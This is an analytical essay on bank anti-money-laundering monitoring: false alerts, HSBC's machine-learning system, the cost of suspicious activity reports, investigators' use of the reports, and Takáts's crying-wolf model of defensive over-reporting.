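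The number of false alerts rises when a bank checks individual payments instead of customers. HSBC checks about 980 million transactions a month, according to its *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, HSBC would have about 98,000 false alerts a month.

Matching names against a list also produces false alerts. American banks must compare customers and payments with the government's sanctions lists, and many innocent people share a name with somebody on them. The Bank Policy Institute found that this work employed more than 915 people at the surveyed banks and cost roughly $173 million. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004 percent, or four in ten million, apparently of everything the banks screened. Some banks found no true matches among their customers. The "high-risk" profile in Egan and Heim's scheme would contain clearer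 facts than a name, but it would also rely on sanctions and export-control lists.

### Replacing the rules with machine learning

Banks tried for years to reduce the share of false alerts by adjusting their rules. EY (2018) surveyed banks, mainly in Europe and the Middle East, and found that the share of alerts that became suspicion reports had not improved since 2014.

HSBC then developed a machine-learning system with Google and trained it on customer data without specifying which patterns to look for. May (2023), in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, compared the 12 months after the switch with the previous 12 months, when HSBC still used rules. The number of alerts fell by 60 percent. HSBC identified twice as much financial crime among its commercial customers and almost four times as much among its retail customers.

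If two to four times as many findings come from 40 percent as many alerts, each alert yields, on average, five to ten times as many findings as before. May doesn't give HSBC's starting rate. If it was 4 percent, as at the American banks, the new rate would be between 20 and 40 percent.

These are the best measured results available, but they probably make the system look better than it is. May was an HSBC executive writing on the website of Google's cloud business, which sells the system. The comparison adjusts for the seasons and drops the first month, when a backlog could have distorted the result, but it still compares one year with another. *HSBC*, a case study by the analyst firm Celent, dates the British launch to the second half of 2021, so the British "before" year probably fell in the pandemic, when many people's spending was unusual. A side-by-side trial on the same customers would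 have been more convincing.

HSBC's later statements are broadly consistent but not identical. The bank has also described the 60 percent as a fall in "false positive cases", which is not the same as a fall in alerts. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) reports that Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial-crime risk models, told a conference in 2025 that the new system found more than twice as many SARs as the rules had. Ranatunga added that machine learning was not the only reason.

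In these figures, "financial crime" means activity that HSBC's own staff judged suspicious. The figures don't show how much of it investigators used, or how many of the additional customers were guilty. If most of those customers were guilty, the old rules had been missing at least half of the commercial cases that HSBC could have found and about three quarters of the retail ones, a problem that the complaints about false alerts had not revealed.

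Speed improved as well. May reports that HSBC could detect a suspicious account within eight days of the first alert. According to Celent, the time needed to search two years of British transactions fell from about a month to a few days.

HSBC used AI to choose which customers to flag. Banks are now starting to use AI agents for the work that follows, with several agents taking a case from the first screening through the decision to the written report. Butler expects this to increase filings sharply over the next two to four years. A small team that handles a few cases a week could handle dozens. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, told Butler that agents would guarantee more SARs but not necessarily better ones.

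This is a forecast, and nobody has yet published a bank's filing figures from before and after it adopted agents, but the reasoning is sound. Writing a report takes time, which gives a bank some reason to drop a weak case. If an agent can write the report in minutes, that reason disappears, while the penalty for missing a launderer stays. HSBC's results don't contradict the forecast, since the bank reviewed fewer alerts but found more to report.

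AI agents could also make the reports harder to judge, because they can make a thin case sound thorough, while a reader can often spot a thin report written by a hurried employee. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that the important skill will be recognising when not to trust the AI's output.

In a June 2026 letter described by the law firm Orrick (2026), some members of Congress asked FinCEN to encourage monitoring with AI and to raise the dollar thresholds for currency transaction reports (CTRs) and suspicious activity reports (SARs). According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, if both thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65 percent fewer CTRs but only 21 percent fewer SARs. Law enforcement agencies opposed higher thresholds because they would lose information.

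### Two hours or 21?

FinCEN estimates that a suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours of work, while the Bank Policy Institute estimates 21.41 hours. The estimates differ mostly because they include different tasks.

FinCEN divides the process into six stages: running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning some of them into cases, deciding on each case, recording decisions not to report, and writing and filing the report. Its estimate covers only the last three stages, because FinCEN said it lacked the data to estimate the first three. It assumes 20 minutes to decide on a case that could lead to a new report, and 25 minutes to record why the bank dropped a case. Including writing and filing, the total was 5,462,026 hours for the 2,751,694 SARs of 2019, or 1.98 hours each. The cost was about $206 million, or $75 per report.

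In 2024 the Bank Policy Institute asked 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, for the annual working hours of everyone who handles alerts, investigations and reports. It divided those hours by the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) and got 21.41 hours per SAR. The figure includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR, but excludes know-your-customer staff and the people who design the monitoring systems (Bank Policy Institute, 2024). It also excludes reports that concern only fraud, according to the accompanying press release, *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024). The 15 banks file over 550,000 SARs a year, which at that rate is the full-time work of about 5,700 people.

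The two estimates are easier to reconcile than the institute's press release suggests. If these banks had 25 alerts for every SAR, as the 19 banks did in 2017, an average of 47 more minutes per alert would account for the whole difference. That is plausible when most alerts take a few minutes and some take days.

Despite its source, the institute's figure is more useful for designing a new monitoring duty. FinCEN's estimate covers only the time a company spends on paperwork once it has found something, and the company will spend most of its time looking.

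### What banks spend

GAO, which had no stake in the argument, reached a similar conclusion about how banks spend the money. At the banks that could separate the costs, about 83 percent of spending on suspicion reports went to monitoring and investigating, and only 7 percent to completing and filing the reports. GAO chose 11 banks that differed from one another, and cautions that they don't represent the whole industry.

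The average cost of a SAR ranged from $309 to $17,773 across the banks. The highest average was at a small community bank that filed two SARs all year, both about possible fraud against elderly customers, and spent about 80 hours on each. At the bank with the lowest average, most reports concerned the structuring of cash deposits, and staff needed less than two hours for each. The two largest banks, which filed thousands, averaged $499 and $1,325 per report.

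A CTR cost between $3 and $12. Staff only had to confirm that the cash exceeded the limit and fill in a short form, which took 19 minutes on average. The bank that spent $499 on a SAR could have filed about 60 CTRs for the same money, and the bank that spent $1,325 could have filed about 330.

The banks spent an average of $15 on identity checks for each new account, with a range from $5 to $44. A personal account took about half an hour, while a business account took more than an hour, often because the bank had to find out who owned the company. Although each check was cheap, customer checks made up an average of 29 percent of compliance costs, slightly more than all the reports combined.

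Total direct costs ran from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. Relative to their size, small banks spent more, about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest compared with 0.6 percent at the three largest. Part of the reason is that software costs a lot to buy but little to reuse. In 2018, FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of names sought by investigators. Ten of the 11 institutions had software to search for the names, and most of these needed an hour or less per list. The other, a credit union, looked up every name by hand, which took eight hours per list and, in all, about a third of its compliance budget.

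People in Washington cite much larger totals. The members of Congress who wrote to FinCEN in June 2026 put the annual cost to the financial sector at $59 billion, according to Orrick. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, mentions a 2024 survey that found more than $60 billion. Egan and Heim's figure of $40.7 billion for 2022 also came from the industry.

These totals are hard to reconcile with what banks reported when asked directly. The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute study employed over 14,000 people on Bank Secrecy Act compliance and spent about $2.4 billion. To reach $59 billion, the rest of the financial sector would have to spend more than 20 times as much as these banks did. Costs have risen since 2017, and the sector includes casinos, insurers and brokers as well as banks. Even so, the larger totals probably either include a good deal of work that the act doesn't require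 or are too high.

For banks, GAO's figures from 2018 are still the best official ones, because FinCEN's newer survey won't cover banks. In 2025 FinCEN planned to survey only nonbank firms. It expected 279,715 of them to spend eight hours each responding, or more than two million hours in total, according to American Banker's *Fincen seeks comment on costs of nonbank AML compliance*. By April 2026 the plan had shrunk to a voluntary pilot among money services businesses, as Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026) describes. The trade groups CFES and AFC ran their own small survey of financial-technology firms, and nearly 40 percent of respondents reported spending over $1 million a year on compliance staff.

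### Customers who look risky

False alarms harm customers as well as banks. HSBC acknowledges that it used to phone people unnecessarily about legitimate payments. These calls are a nuisance, but a false alarm can also lead to a customer losing their account.

A bank does not have to close an account after filing a suspicious activity report, but closing it ends the alerts. At the largest bank in GAO's study, the average report cost $1,325, and a customer whose odd payments continue can lead to another every 90 days. A small business that brings in a few hundred dollars a year in fees would not be worth keeping at that cost, even if the bank did not believe it had done anything wrong. The study found that banks generally did not try to recover compliance costs directly from customers, and instead limited access to some higher-risk products and services.

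The Bank Policy Institute study counted about 2.36 million "high risk" customers at its 19 banks. In 2017, a median of about 6 percent of them were the subject of a SAR, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent. Banks have to examine high-risk customers more closely, so these customers cost more to keep, even though the great majority did nothing that their own bank considered worth reporting that year.

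Money services businesses are the typical case. They deal mostly in cash and often serve people without bank accounts, and a bank has to assess the risk of each one. One credit union in GAO's study, with total assets under $200 million, had kept such customers and therefore filed 17,691 currency transaction reports (CTRs) in a year, more than any other institution in the study except the two largest banks. It could have applied to exempt the businesses, but decided that the applications and annual reviews would take longer than filing the reports. The reports cost it about $3 each, or roughly $53,000 in total. Another small institution could easily have decided that these customers were not worth keeping.

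The evidence on account closures is much thinner than the evidence on alerts. Banks drop customers for many reasons, and a bank may send the same letter whether it suspects laundering or wants to save money. It also cannot mention a SAR, even if the report was the reason for the closure. The banks' lobby also has an interest in blaming regulators. Baer complained in testimony of "adverse collateral consequences" from examiners who count alerts and reports instead of asking whether a bank catches criminals.

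Regulators have started to make it cheaper for banks to keep customers they have reported. In October 2025, guidance on the Federal Reserve website clarified that a bank does not have to do a separate review after each SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, and may rely on its normal monitoring. FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 would let banks move effort from low-risk customers to higher-risk ones. This should reduce the number of pointless alerts overall, but it could make high-risk customers, including some who have been reported, even more expensive to keep.

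## What do investigators get from the reports, and how soon?

Banks pay to produce the reports, and some customers lose their accounts because of them. The benefits should show up in criminal cases. FinCEN and its critics mostly cite the same official figures for fiscal 2025 but disagree about whether the system works.

### Two readings of the same year

Defenders of the system point to how often investigators use it. FinCEN counts 63.9 million searches of its data that year, as well as 5,957 arrests and 2,795 convictions of FBI subjects tied to bank filings. IRS Criminal Investigation, the tax agency's financial crime branch, found at least one filing on the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases it opened. Its chief, Guy Ficco, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" (Bramwell, 2026, *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*).

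According to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 11.7 percent of the cases opened that year began with a BSA filing. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) concludes that most reports help only after the police have noticed a crime. Anthony argues that the police could get the information with a warrant instead, so banks would not have to report millions of people whom nobody suspects.

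The 11.7 percent covers SARs, CTRs and a few rarer forms. Of the cases that began with any of these, 89.3 percent began with a SAR, so the share of all cases that began with a SAR is

0.117 × 0.893 = 0.104

or about 10 percent. The total number of cases, 2,792, is in IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025*. (The same report lists 541 "Bank Secrecy Act" investigations, which is a different count.)

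| IRS criminal cases opened in fiscal 2025 | Share | Number (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject appears in a filing | 88.6% | About 2,470 |
| Began with any filing | 11.7% | About 327 |
| Began with a SAR | 10.4% | About 292 |
| Began with a CTR | 1.1% | About 30 |

Anthony gives 11.7 percent as the share for SARs alone, and the 275 in the title depends on an estimated total of 2,631 cases. The system performs slightly better on the correct figures, but the argument still holds.

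The one case in ten that began with a report may matter more than that share suggests, because some of those 292 crimes might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The number of cases also depends heavily on staff. IRS Criminal Investigation has roughly 2,000 agents, who each open one or two cases a year. Another million SARs would hardly change how many cases they open, so most additional reports have little chance of starting one, however good they are.

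The 88.6 percent is less impressive than it looks because two-thirds of the main subjects had a CTR, and most CTRs record lawful cash transactions. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found nearly 11 million business customers in one year's CTRs. A restaurant owner under investigation for tax evasion is probably in the database simply because restaurants take cash. The share also varies with the crime. According to the IRS, 99 percent of its refund-fraud cases from fiscal 2023 to 2025 had a filing on the main subject, compared with 63 percent of its employment-tax cases.

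Banks filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) on nearly 80 percent of the main subjects. That figure is harder to dismiss, because a bank must suspect something to file one. But sometimes the investigation comes first, and the bank files only after receiving a subpoena about the customer.

IRS Criminal Investigation also reports a 98 percent conviction rate for cases with a filing, averaged over three years, while its rate for all cases in 2025 was 89 percent. This looks like a benefit of the filings. But cases with a filing made up 88.6 percent of those it recommended for prosecution. If the two rates were comparable, the remaining cases would have a conviction rate of only

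(0.89 − 0.886 × 0.98) / 0.114 = 0.19

or 19 percent. That is hard to believe, so the two rates probably count different things.

Similar caution applies to the number of searches. Federal agencies ran 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches in their own systems, and the other 2.5 million went through FinCEN's search tool. IRS Criminal Investigation ran 3.9 million, about 1,400 for every case it opened, so probably many of them were automatic. Anthony recounts that William Fox, a former FinCEN director, once asked the FBI what it used the data for and was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

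### Why convictions divided by reports is not a yield

Banks and other firms filed 26.3 million SARs and CTRs in fiscal 2025. The FBI's 2,795 convictions equal 0.01 percent of that number. Anthony divides the 5,957 arrests by all filings and gets 0.02 percent, but neither figure measures how often a report is useful.

One case can use hundreds of reports. FinCEN gives annual awards to investigators who made good use of bank filings, and the 37 cases nominated in 2025 drew on 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case. Even these cases produced only 96 convictions, or 0.6 per 100 reports. A low ratio doesn't mean an investigation failed, since a fraud ring with 40 bank accounts could easily generate 400 reports and three defendants.

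The years don't match either. A conviction in 2025 may involve payments from 2019, while most of the reports filed in 2025 have not yet had time to contribute to a conviction. The division also leaves out cases brought by state police and by federal agencies other than the FBI.

These problems make the reports look less useful than they are. The phrase "tied to" has the opposite effect, because it only means that a filing on the person exists. The FBI might have caught many of the same people without the filings.

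According to the FBI's more detailed figures, about 8,300 subjects in five of its programs appeared in about 20,100 SARs, or 2.4 per subject. Those SARs would be around 0.4 percent of a year's total. The share of active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR ranged from 15 percent for international terrorism to 48 percent for organised drug crime. The FBI does not say how many of those investigations began with a report.

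Measuring the real yield of SARs would require following a random sample for perhaps ten years and checking whether each gave an investigator new information. In February 2024 GAO found that the government lacked complete data even on the outcomes of its money-laundering investigations. Each agency keeps its own records, and when two agencies work on a case together, both may count the conviction. According to Justice Department data, between about 820 and 1,200 defendants charged under laundering laws were found guilty each year from 2018 to 2022. These figures omit people charged only with the underlying crime, such as drug trafficking, and people whose laundering charge was dropped in a plea bargain.

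GAO asked the Justice Department to develop a common method. A group of drug and organised-crime task forces was building a shared database, but the department closed the group in 2025. GAO still lists its recommendation as open. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 does not cover how openly agencies report their use of the data, so it won't fix this.

FinCEN has survey results rather than data on outcomes. About 1,400 users responded in 2025, and 91 percent of those who search the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. GAO found that earlier surveys had response rates of 2 to 10 percent, and people who rely on a database are more likely to answer questions about it. In the latest survey, 86 percent said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. This could be consistent with the 11.7 percent, although Anthony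 thinks the two figures conflict. An investigator who opened one case out of 20 because of a report could truthfully answer yes.

### Who opens the cash reports?

Firms filed more than 167 million CTRs in fiscal 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4 percent, through FinCEN's portal. GAO also counted the reports that agencies opened in 2023 in either the portal or their own systems. These made up less than 3 percent of the ten years' filings, a lower share because the count covers only one year of use.

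Access records can overstate or understate how many CTRs investigators use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. The tax investigators' system records an access whenever a page with CTR information loads, even if the agent is looking at something else on the page. But users of the portal can read some of a report's contents in the search results without opening it, and this leaves no record.

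Agencies continue to open reports for the first time years after filing. They opened 5.7 percent of CTRs within about three years of filing and 6.6 percent within five. For reports filed in 2014, the only ones old enough to check, the share reached 7.6 percent after nine years. Roughly a quarter of the reports opened within nine years therefore seem to be first opened more than three years after filing.

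That might justify storing reports that look useless, as long as nobody can predict which ones will matter, but GAO found some clues. In 2023 agencies opened nearly 10 percent of recent CTRs from money services businesses, but less than 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions. They opened only 1.6 percent of the reports on restaurants and bars, compared with 2.3 percent overall. The difference is small, and exempting all restaurants and bars would have removed about 132,000 reports that agencies opened that year.

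A higher threshold would eliminate far more reports. If the $10,000 threshold from 1972 had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer CTRs each year. IRS Criminal Investigation objects that in 46 percent of its 2025 cases, the main subject had a CTR for less than $20,000. It doesn't say how many of those cases would have failed without the CTR.

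GAO asked agencies what they would have done without CTRs. An estimated 90 percent could have used SARs instead, and 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently. For ordinary bank records, the corresponding figures were 91 and 51 percent. These answers only partly support Anthony's point about warrants, because an investigator has to know which bank to ask for records, and a database can reveal an account at a bank the investigator hadn't considered. About three-quarters of the agencies said this kind of account information was a very important feature of CTRs.

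### Europe, and the money that is never found

European figures come closer to measuring how often investigators follow up on reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that about 10 percent of suspicion reports led to further investigation, a share that had barely changed since 2006. American banks saw follow-up on 4 percent of their reports, but that figure counts only the times law enforcement contacted the bank.

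The European average also combines very different systems. Roughly two-thirds of the reports came from the United Kingdom, then still in the EU, and the Netherlands. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and a government office decides which are suspicious, so the Dutch total includes many reports that were never judged suspicious. British police forces can search the reports directly, and a useful search may never appear in the statistics as an investigation.

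Other researchers have estimated how much criminal money the authorities seize. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) put criminal proceeds in the EU at about €110 billion a year. From 2010 to 2014, the authorities froze about €2.4 billion of this a year (2.2 percent) and confiscated €1.2 billion (1.1 percent). The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that the share seized worldwide was below 1 percent and probably around 0.2 percent. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that anti-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances.

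All of these depend on an estimate of total criminal income, which is uncertain because criminals don't report it. Europol's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the true total were €55 billion, the confiscated share would be 2.2 percent instead of 1.1, which is still very small. The seizure figures are also incomplete. In the United States, the Justice Department's asset system recorded between $414 million and $1.6 billion in laundering-related seizures each year from 2018 to 2022, but it leaves out many seizures by Treasury and Homeland Security agencies. The recorded seizures would be 0.1 to 0.5 percent of annual criminal proceeds, based on the Treasury's old estimate of $300 billion.

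The seizure figures are a poor test of how useful bank reports are, because police seize cash from cars and houses without a bank's help, and a report can help convict someone who has already spent the money. But the figures do show that monitoring does not regularly deprive criminals of their income.

### Does it deter anyone?

Monitoring could still be worthwhile if it deterred money laundering. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about CTRs and change their behaviour to avoid them. Many added that this makes criminals easier to catch in other ways. Someone who splits $40,000 into five deposits avoids a CTR, but the bank may file a SAR for structuring. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring each year from 2019 to 2023.

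This is good evidence that people respond to the rules, but weak evidence that they commit fewer crimes. A launderer could switch to a casino, a cryptocurrency exchange or a friend's restaurant, and the drug sales would continue. The 900,000 also includes customers who split deposits innocently, for instance because they found the form a nuisance and didn't know that avoiding it was illegal.

Launderers' fees could provide evidence of deterrence, since they should rise if monitoring makes laundering harder or riskier. US officials have reported that Chinese networks launder money for Mexican drug cartels at unusually low fees. This suggests that the work has not become very difficult, although the networks can also afford to charge the cartels little because they profit from selling the dollars to Chinese customers evading their country's limits on moving money abroad. Nobody seems to have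 a convincing estimate of how much laundering, or how much crime, the reports prevent.

### Three months for one report

A bank must file a SAR within 30 days of deciding that an activity is suspicious, or within 60 days if it has no suspect, and much of the delay comes before that decision. Suppose the Ohio importer's $58,000 leaves on 2 March and its bank runs the monitoring software monthly. The alert appears on 31 March. Staff spend four weeks asking for an invoice and decide on 28 April that the payment is suspicious. The report is due on 28 May, almost three months after the money left. If the odd transfers continue, the next report is due 120 days after the first, in late September.

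A bank can be much faster, but someone still has to read the report. The review teams that IRS Criminal Investigation leads or joins in the 94 federal court districts come closest to doing this routinely. Team members from different agencies meet regularly, look through the filings and assign promising leads. Bramwell reports that the teams seized $385.4 million in assets over three years, or about $128 million a year.

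A break-in at FinCEN in November 2026 gave a small test of how urgent the filings are. An intruder reached some of its systems and FinCEN took several offline, but the filing website kept working (Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). The hotline for urgent reports also stayed open. FinCEN gave affected filers until 30 December to file (Constantin, 2026, *FinCEN hack*). A delay of several weeks is tolerable if SARs serve as a store of records, but it would be hard to accept if the government relied on them to stop crimes in progress. A theft from the store would be serious because it would expose years of untested suspicions. FinCEN had not said whether the intruder took or altered any data.

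### Faster channels

FinCEN's Rapid Response Program handles payments that a victim or bank has already identified as stolen. Suppose a hospital pays $900,000 to what it thinks is a supplier, then learns that a hacker sent the invoice. The hospital tells law enforcement, which passes the details to FinCEN. FinCEN contacts its counterpart in the country where the money went, so that the authorities or the bank there can freeze it before it moves on.

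In fiscal 2025 the program received 392 referrals covering $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze half of that, $182.2 million, and $95.5 million went back to victims. About half of the frozen money came from frauds like the one against the hospital, in which criminals use a hacked or imitated email account to redirect a payment.

Freezing half is far better than the 1 or 2 percent in the European estimates, but the comparison overstates the program's success because the $362.6 million includes only thefts that somebody noticed and referred. Still, the program has a real advantage. The victim wants the authorities to find the payment and can identify exactly which one it was, so nobody has to pick it out of millions of innocent transfers.

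Under Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, an agency with credible evidence of laundering or terrorism can send a suspect's name to FinCEN, which asks thousands of banks and other firms whether they have a matching account or transaction. The firms normally have two weeks to search. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. A match only shows where to look, and the agency still needs a subpoena or similar order to get the records. Investigators used this channel in 14 of the 37 cases nominated for FinCEN's awards.

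British law can stop the payment itself. A bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money risks committing a crime by going ahead, unless it reports the suspicion and asks the National Crime Agency for consent. If the agency doesn't reply within seven working days, the bank may proceed. If the agency refuses, the bank must hold the money for another 31 days while investigators seek a court order, and a court can extend this by up to 186 days.

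In the year to March 2020, British firms filed about 573,000 suspicion reports, of which about 62,000 were such requests. The agency credited the requests with keeping about £172 million from suspects. It refuses only a small share, so most of the held payments eventually go through. These delays can seriously harm innocent customers. In Britain, the importer might have waited more than a week to pay a factory, and the bank could not have told the importer why.

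The procedure would also have been of little use in the American example, because the importer's bank did not learn that the $58,000 payment was odd until several weeks after sending it. A bank can ask permission only if it suspects a payment before sending it, which requires a teller, a real-time check or an earlier suspicion about the customer.

| Channel | What starts it | Usual time limit | Immediate result |
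|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | Bank's suspicion | 30 or 60 days after the bank's decision | Entry in FinCEN's database |
| Rapid Response Program | Victim or bank reports a theft | None fixed; depends on how fast the money moves | Possible freeze abroad |
| Section 314(a) | Agency names a suspect | Two weeks | List of institutions with a match |
| British consent request | Bank's suspicion before a payment | Seven working days, longer after a refusal | Payment waits |

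### An archive or a warning?

Investigators usually have a suspect first and then check what the banks have reported, so the reports serve mainly as an archive. At IRS Criminal Investigation, roughly eight in ten main subjects had a SAR, but only one case in ten began with one. The agency specialises in financial crime, so it probably starts a larger share of its cases from bank reports than most other agencies do. The filing deadlines, the searches by name and the use of old CTRs also fit the use of the reports as an archive.

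Such an archive preserves the names, accounts and dates that connect a suspect to money, sometimes from years before investigators opened a case, but it does little to stop an activity that ends within a few weeks.

Some SARs do serve as warnings. About 292 tax-agency cases in a year began with one, and the total across all agencies must be higher, though nobody publishes it. Judging by the faster channels, a more reliable warning seems to need a victim who complains, a suspect somebody can name, or a bank that notices the problem while it still holds the money.

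## Why do banks report so much, and would compute providers do the same?

An archive can hold many useless reports without much harm, because investigators search it by name and never see most of them. In a warning system, somebody has to read all hundred warnings a bank sends, even if only two matter. Banks know this, but many still practise defensive filing, reporting weakly suspicious activity to avoid a penalty for having missed something. Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was once wrongly reported for money laundering.

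Takáts built a mathematical model of this problem, which he calls "crying wolf." In the model, even an honest and diligent bank sends the government too many reports, because the law punishes it for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting harmless transactions.

### The crying-wolf model

The model follows a single transfer. Before anyone looks at it, the probability that it is laundering is α. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer and then receives a signal, which is either alarming or reassuring. The signal is right with probability δ, whether the transfer is criminal or lawful. (Takáts calls δ the signal's precision, but it is not the precision of alerts discussed earlier, so "accuracy" is a safer word.)

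After an alarming signal, the probability of laundering is

β₁ = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

and after a reassuring one it is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

The bank then decides whether to report, at a cost of c. If it stays silent, the government may still investigate, with probability I. If the investigation uncovers laundering, the bank pays a fine, F. A bank that reports an honest customer pays nothing beyond the cost of the report. It therefore reports whenever the expected fine is larger than that cost:

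β × I × F > c

A reassuring signal makes β small but never zero. If the fine is large enough, the bank will report a transfer that it believes is almost certainly innocent. This happens when

F > c / (β₀ × I)

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose one transfer in 100 is laundering, the signal is right 90 percent of the time, the government investigates 10 percent of unreported transfers, and a report costs $50. An alarming signal then means an 8.3 percent chance of laundering (one in 12), and a reassuring signal means a 0.11 percent chance (one in 892). The bank will report an alarming transfer if the fine is above

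$50 / (0.083 × 0.1) = about $6,000

and a reassuring one if the fine is above

$50 / (0.00112 × 0.1) = about $446,000.

Between these two amounts the bank reports selectively, which is what the government wants. Above $446,000 it reports every transfer, so the government learns nothing from the reports.

### What changes when the government responds

The illustration fixes the chance of an investigation at 10 percent. In the paper, the government chooses how hard to investigate, and it investigates more when laundering is more likely. Its optimal effort is proportional to β, so it should investigate a reported transfer 74 times as often as an unreported one (8.3 percent divided by 0.11 percent). If it investigated 10 percent of unreported transfers, it would have to investigate 743 percent of reported ones, which is impossible.

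With these values of α and δ, the government in Takáts's solution can investigate at most about 1.3 percent of unreported transfers. If it investigates 1 percent of them, it investigates 74 percent of the reported ones, and useful fines range from $60,000 to $4.46 million. The dollar amounts in the simple version are therefore about ten times too low, but the upper limit is still 74 times the lower one.

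The paper's solution also includes the cost of monitoring, which the simple version ignores. A bank that never looks at its transfers saves that cost on every transfer, so the minimum fine has to be higher. Adding a monitoring cost of $10 per transfer to the simple version would raise the minimum from $6,000 to about $17,000. The upper limit would not change, because a bank that reports everything still has to monitor. If monitoring cost more than $396 per transfer, no fine would produce selective reporting.

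The table follows 1,000 transfers, ten of them laundering, with the government responding as in the paper.

| What the bank does | Reports | Transfers the government investigates | Launderers caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor or report | 0 | 89 | 0.9 |
| Reports after alarming signals only | 108 | 89 | 6.7 |
| Reports everything | 1,000 | 89 | 0.9 |

The government investigates the same number of transfers in each case. It catches about two-thirds of the launderers when the bank reports selectively. If the bank reports every transfer, the government catches no more launderers than it would with no reports, even though the bank has paid for the monitoring and for 1,000 reports.

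Real reporting is less extreme than in the model. There, the government sees only whether the bank filed, while a real SAR includes a written account from which a reader can judge how worried the bank was. Banks also don't report every customer. The 19 large banks discussed earlier closed 96 percent of their alerts without filing. The realistic worry is that banks gradually lower their bar for filing, so that each additional report is a little weaker than the last.

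### Lower fines and a fee for each report

The obvious remedy is to lower the fines back to the useful range. Takáts points out that the bank is an informant here, not the criminal. Severe penalties, which economists often recommend for crimes that are hard to detect, change what the bank reports.

Takáts also proposes charging banks for each report. A $450 fee on top of the $50 cost would raise both limits in the simple version tenfold, to about $60,000 and $4.46 million. Each weak report makes the others less informative, and the fee gives banks a reason to take that into account. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to discourage weak reports, not to raise revenue.

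I find the fee easier to defend on paper than in practice.

Banks would pay the reporting fee that Takáts suggests on good reports as well as bad ones, and politicians would have to justify charging companies for telling the police about terrorists. Takáts's other suggestion, a temporary "safe harbor" in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines, might be easier to defend politically.

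The model also implies that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm, because the government will investigate more and the same fine then puts more pressure on the bank. When reports become cheaper to write, banks start to over-report at lower fines. If an AI agent cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the upper limit on fines in the simple version of the model would fall from $446,000 to $44,600. This gives a more exact reason for the forecast that AI agents will lead banks to file many more SARs.

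### Does the model fit the data?

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States around 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year before the September 11 attacks and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

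All of this fits the model, but a few years of national totals can't show that the fines caused the decline. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. The argument also assumes that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, which nobody can measure well.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. It compares each inspected bank's reports in the quarters before and after the inspection with those of similar banks that were not inspected. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each one for risk from 0 to 5, so the study could measure the quality of reports as well as their number.

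After an inspection, banks filed about 18 percent more reports, or between three and four extra reports per bank each quarter. The unit rated roughly half of the extra reports high-risk, about the same share as before. Nearly all of the increase came from banks that faced disciplinary action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. Reporting hardly changed at banks that passed the inspection.

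The Italian study is the best evidence against a simple version of the crying-wolf theory, in which any pressure on banks produces useless reports. It is weaker evidence against Takáts's model, in which higher fines improve reporting up to a point and then make it worse. Many of the Italian banks had been filing very little (the median was two reports a quarter), so they were probably still below that point. The study doesn't show how pressure affects a bank that already files thousands of reports and fears a billion-dollar fine.

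The study has other weaknesses. The authorities did not choose banks at random, and Gara and colleagues work for the two institutions that carry out the inspections, one of which also rates the reports. One result also points mildly the other way. After an inspection, banks labelled more of their own reports high-risk, but the intelligence unit's ratings showed no clear shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become more worried or wanted to look diligent.

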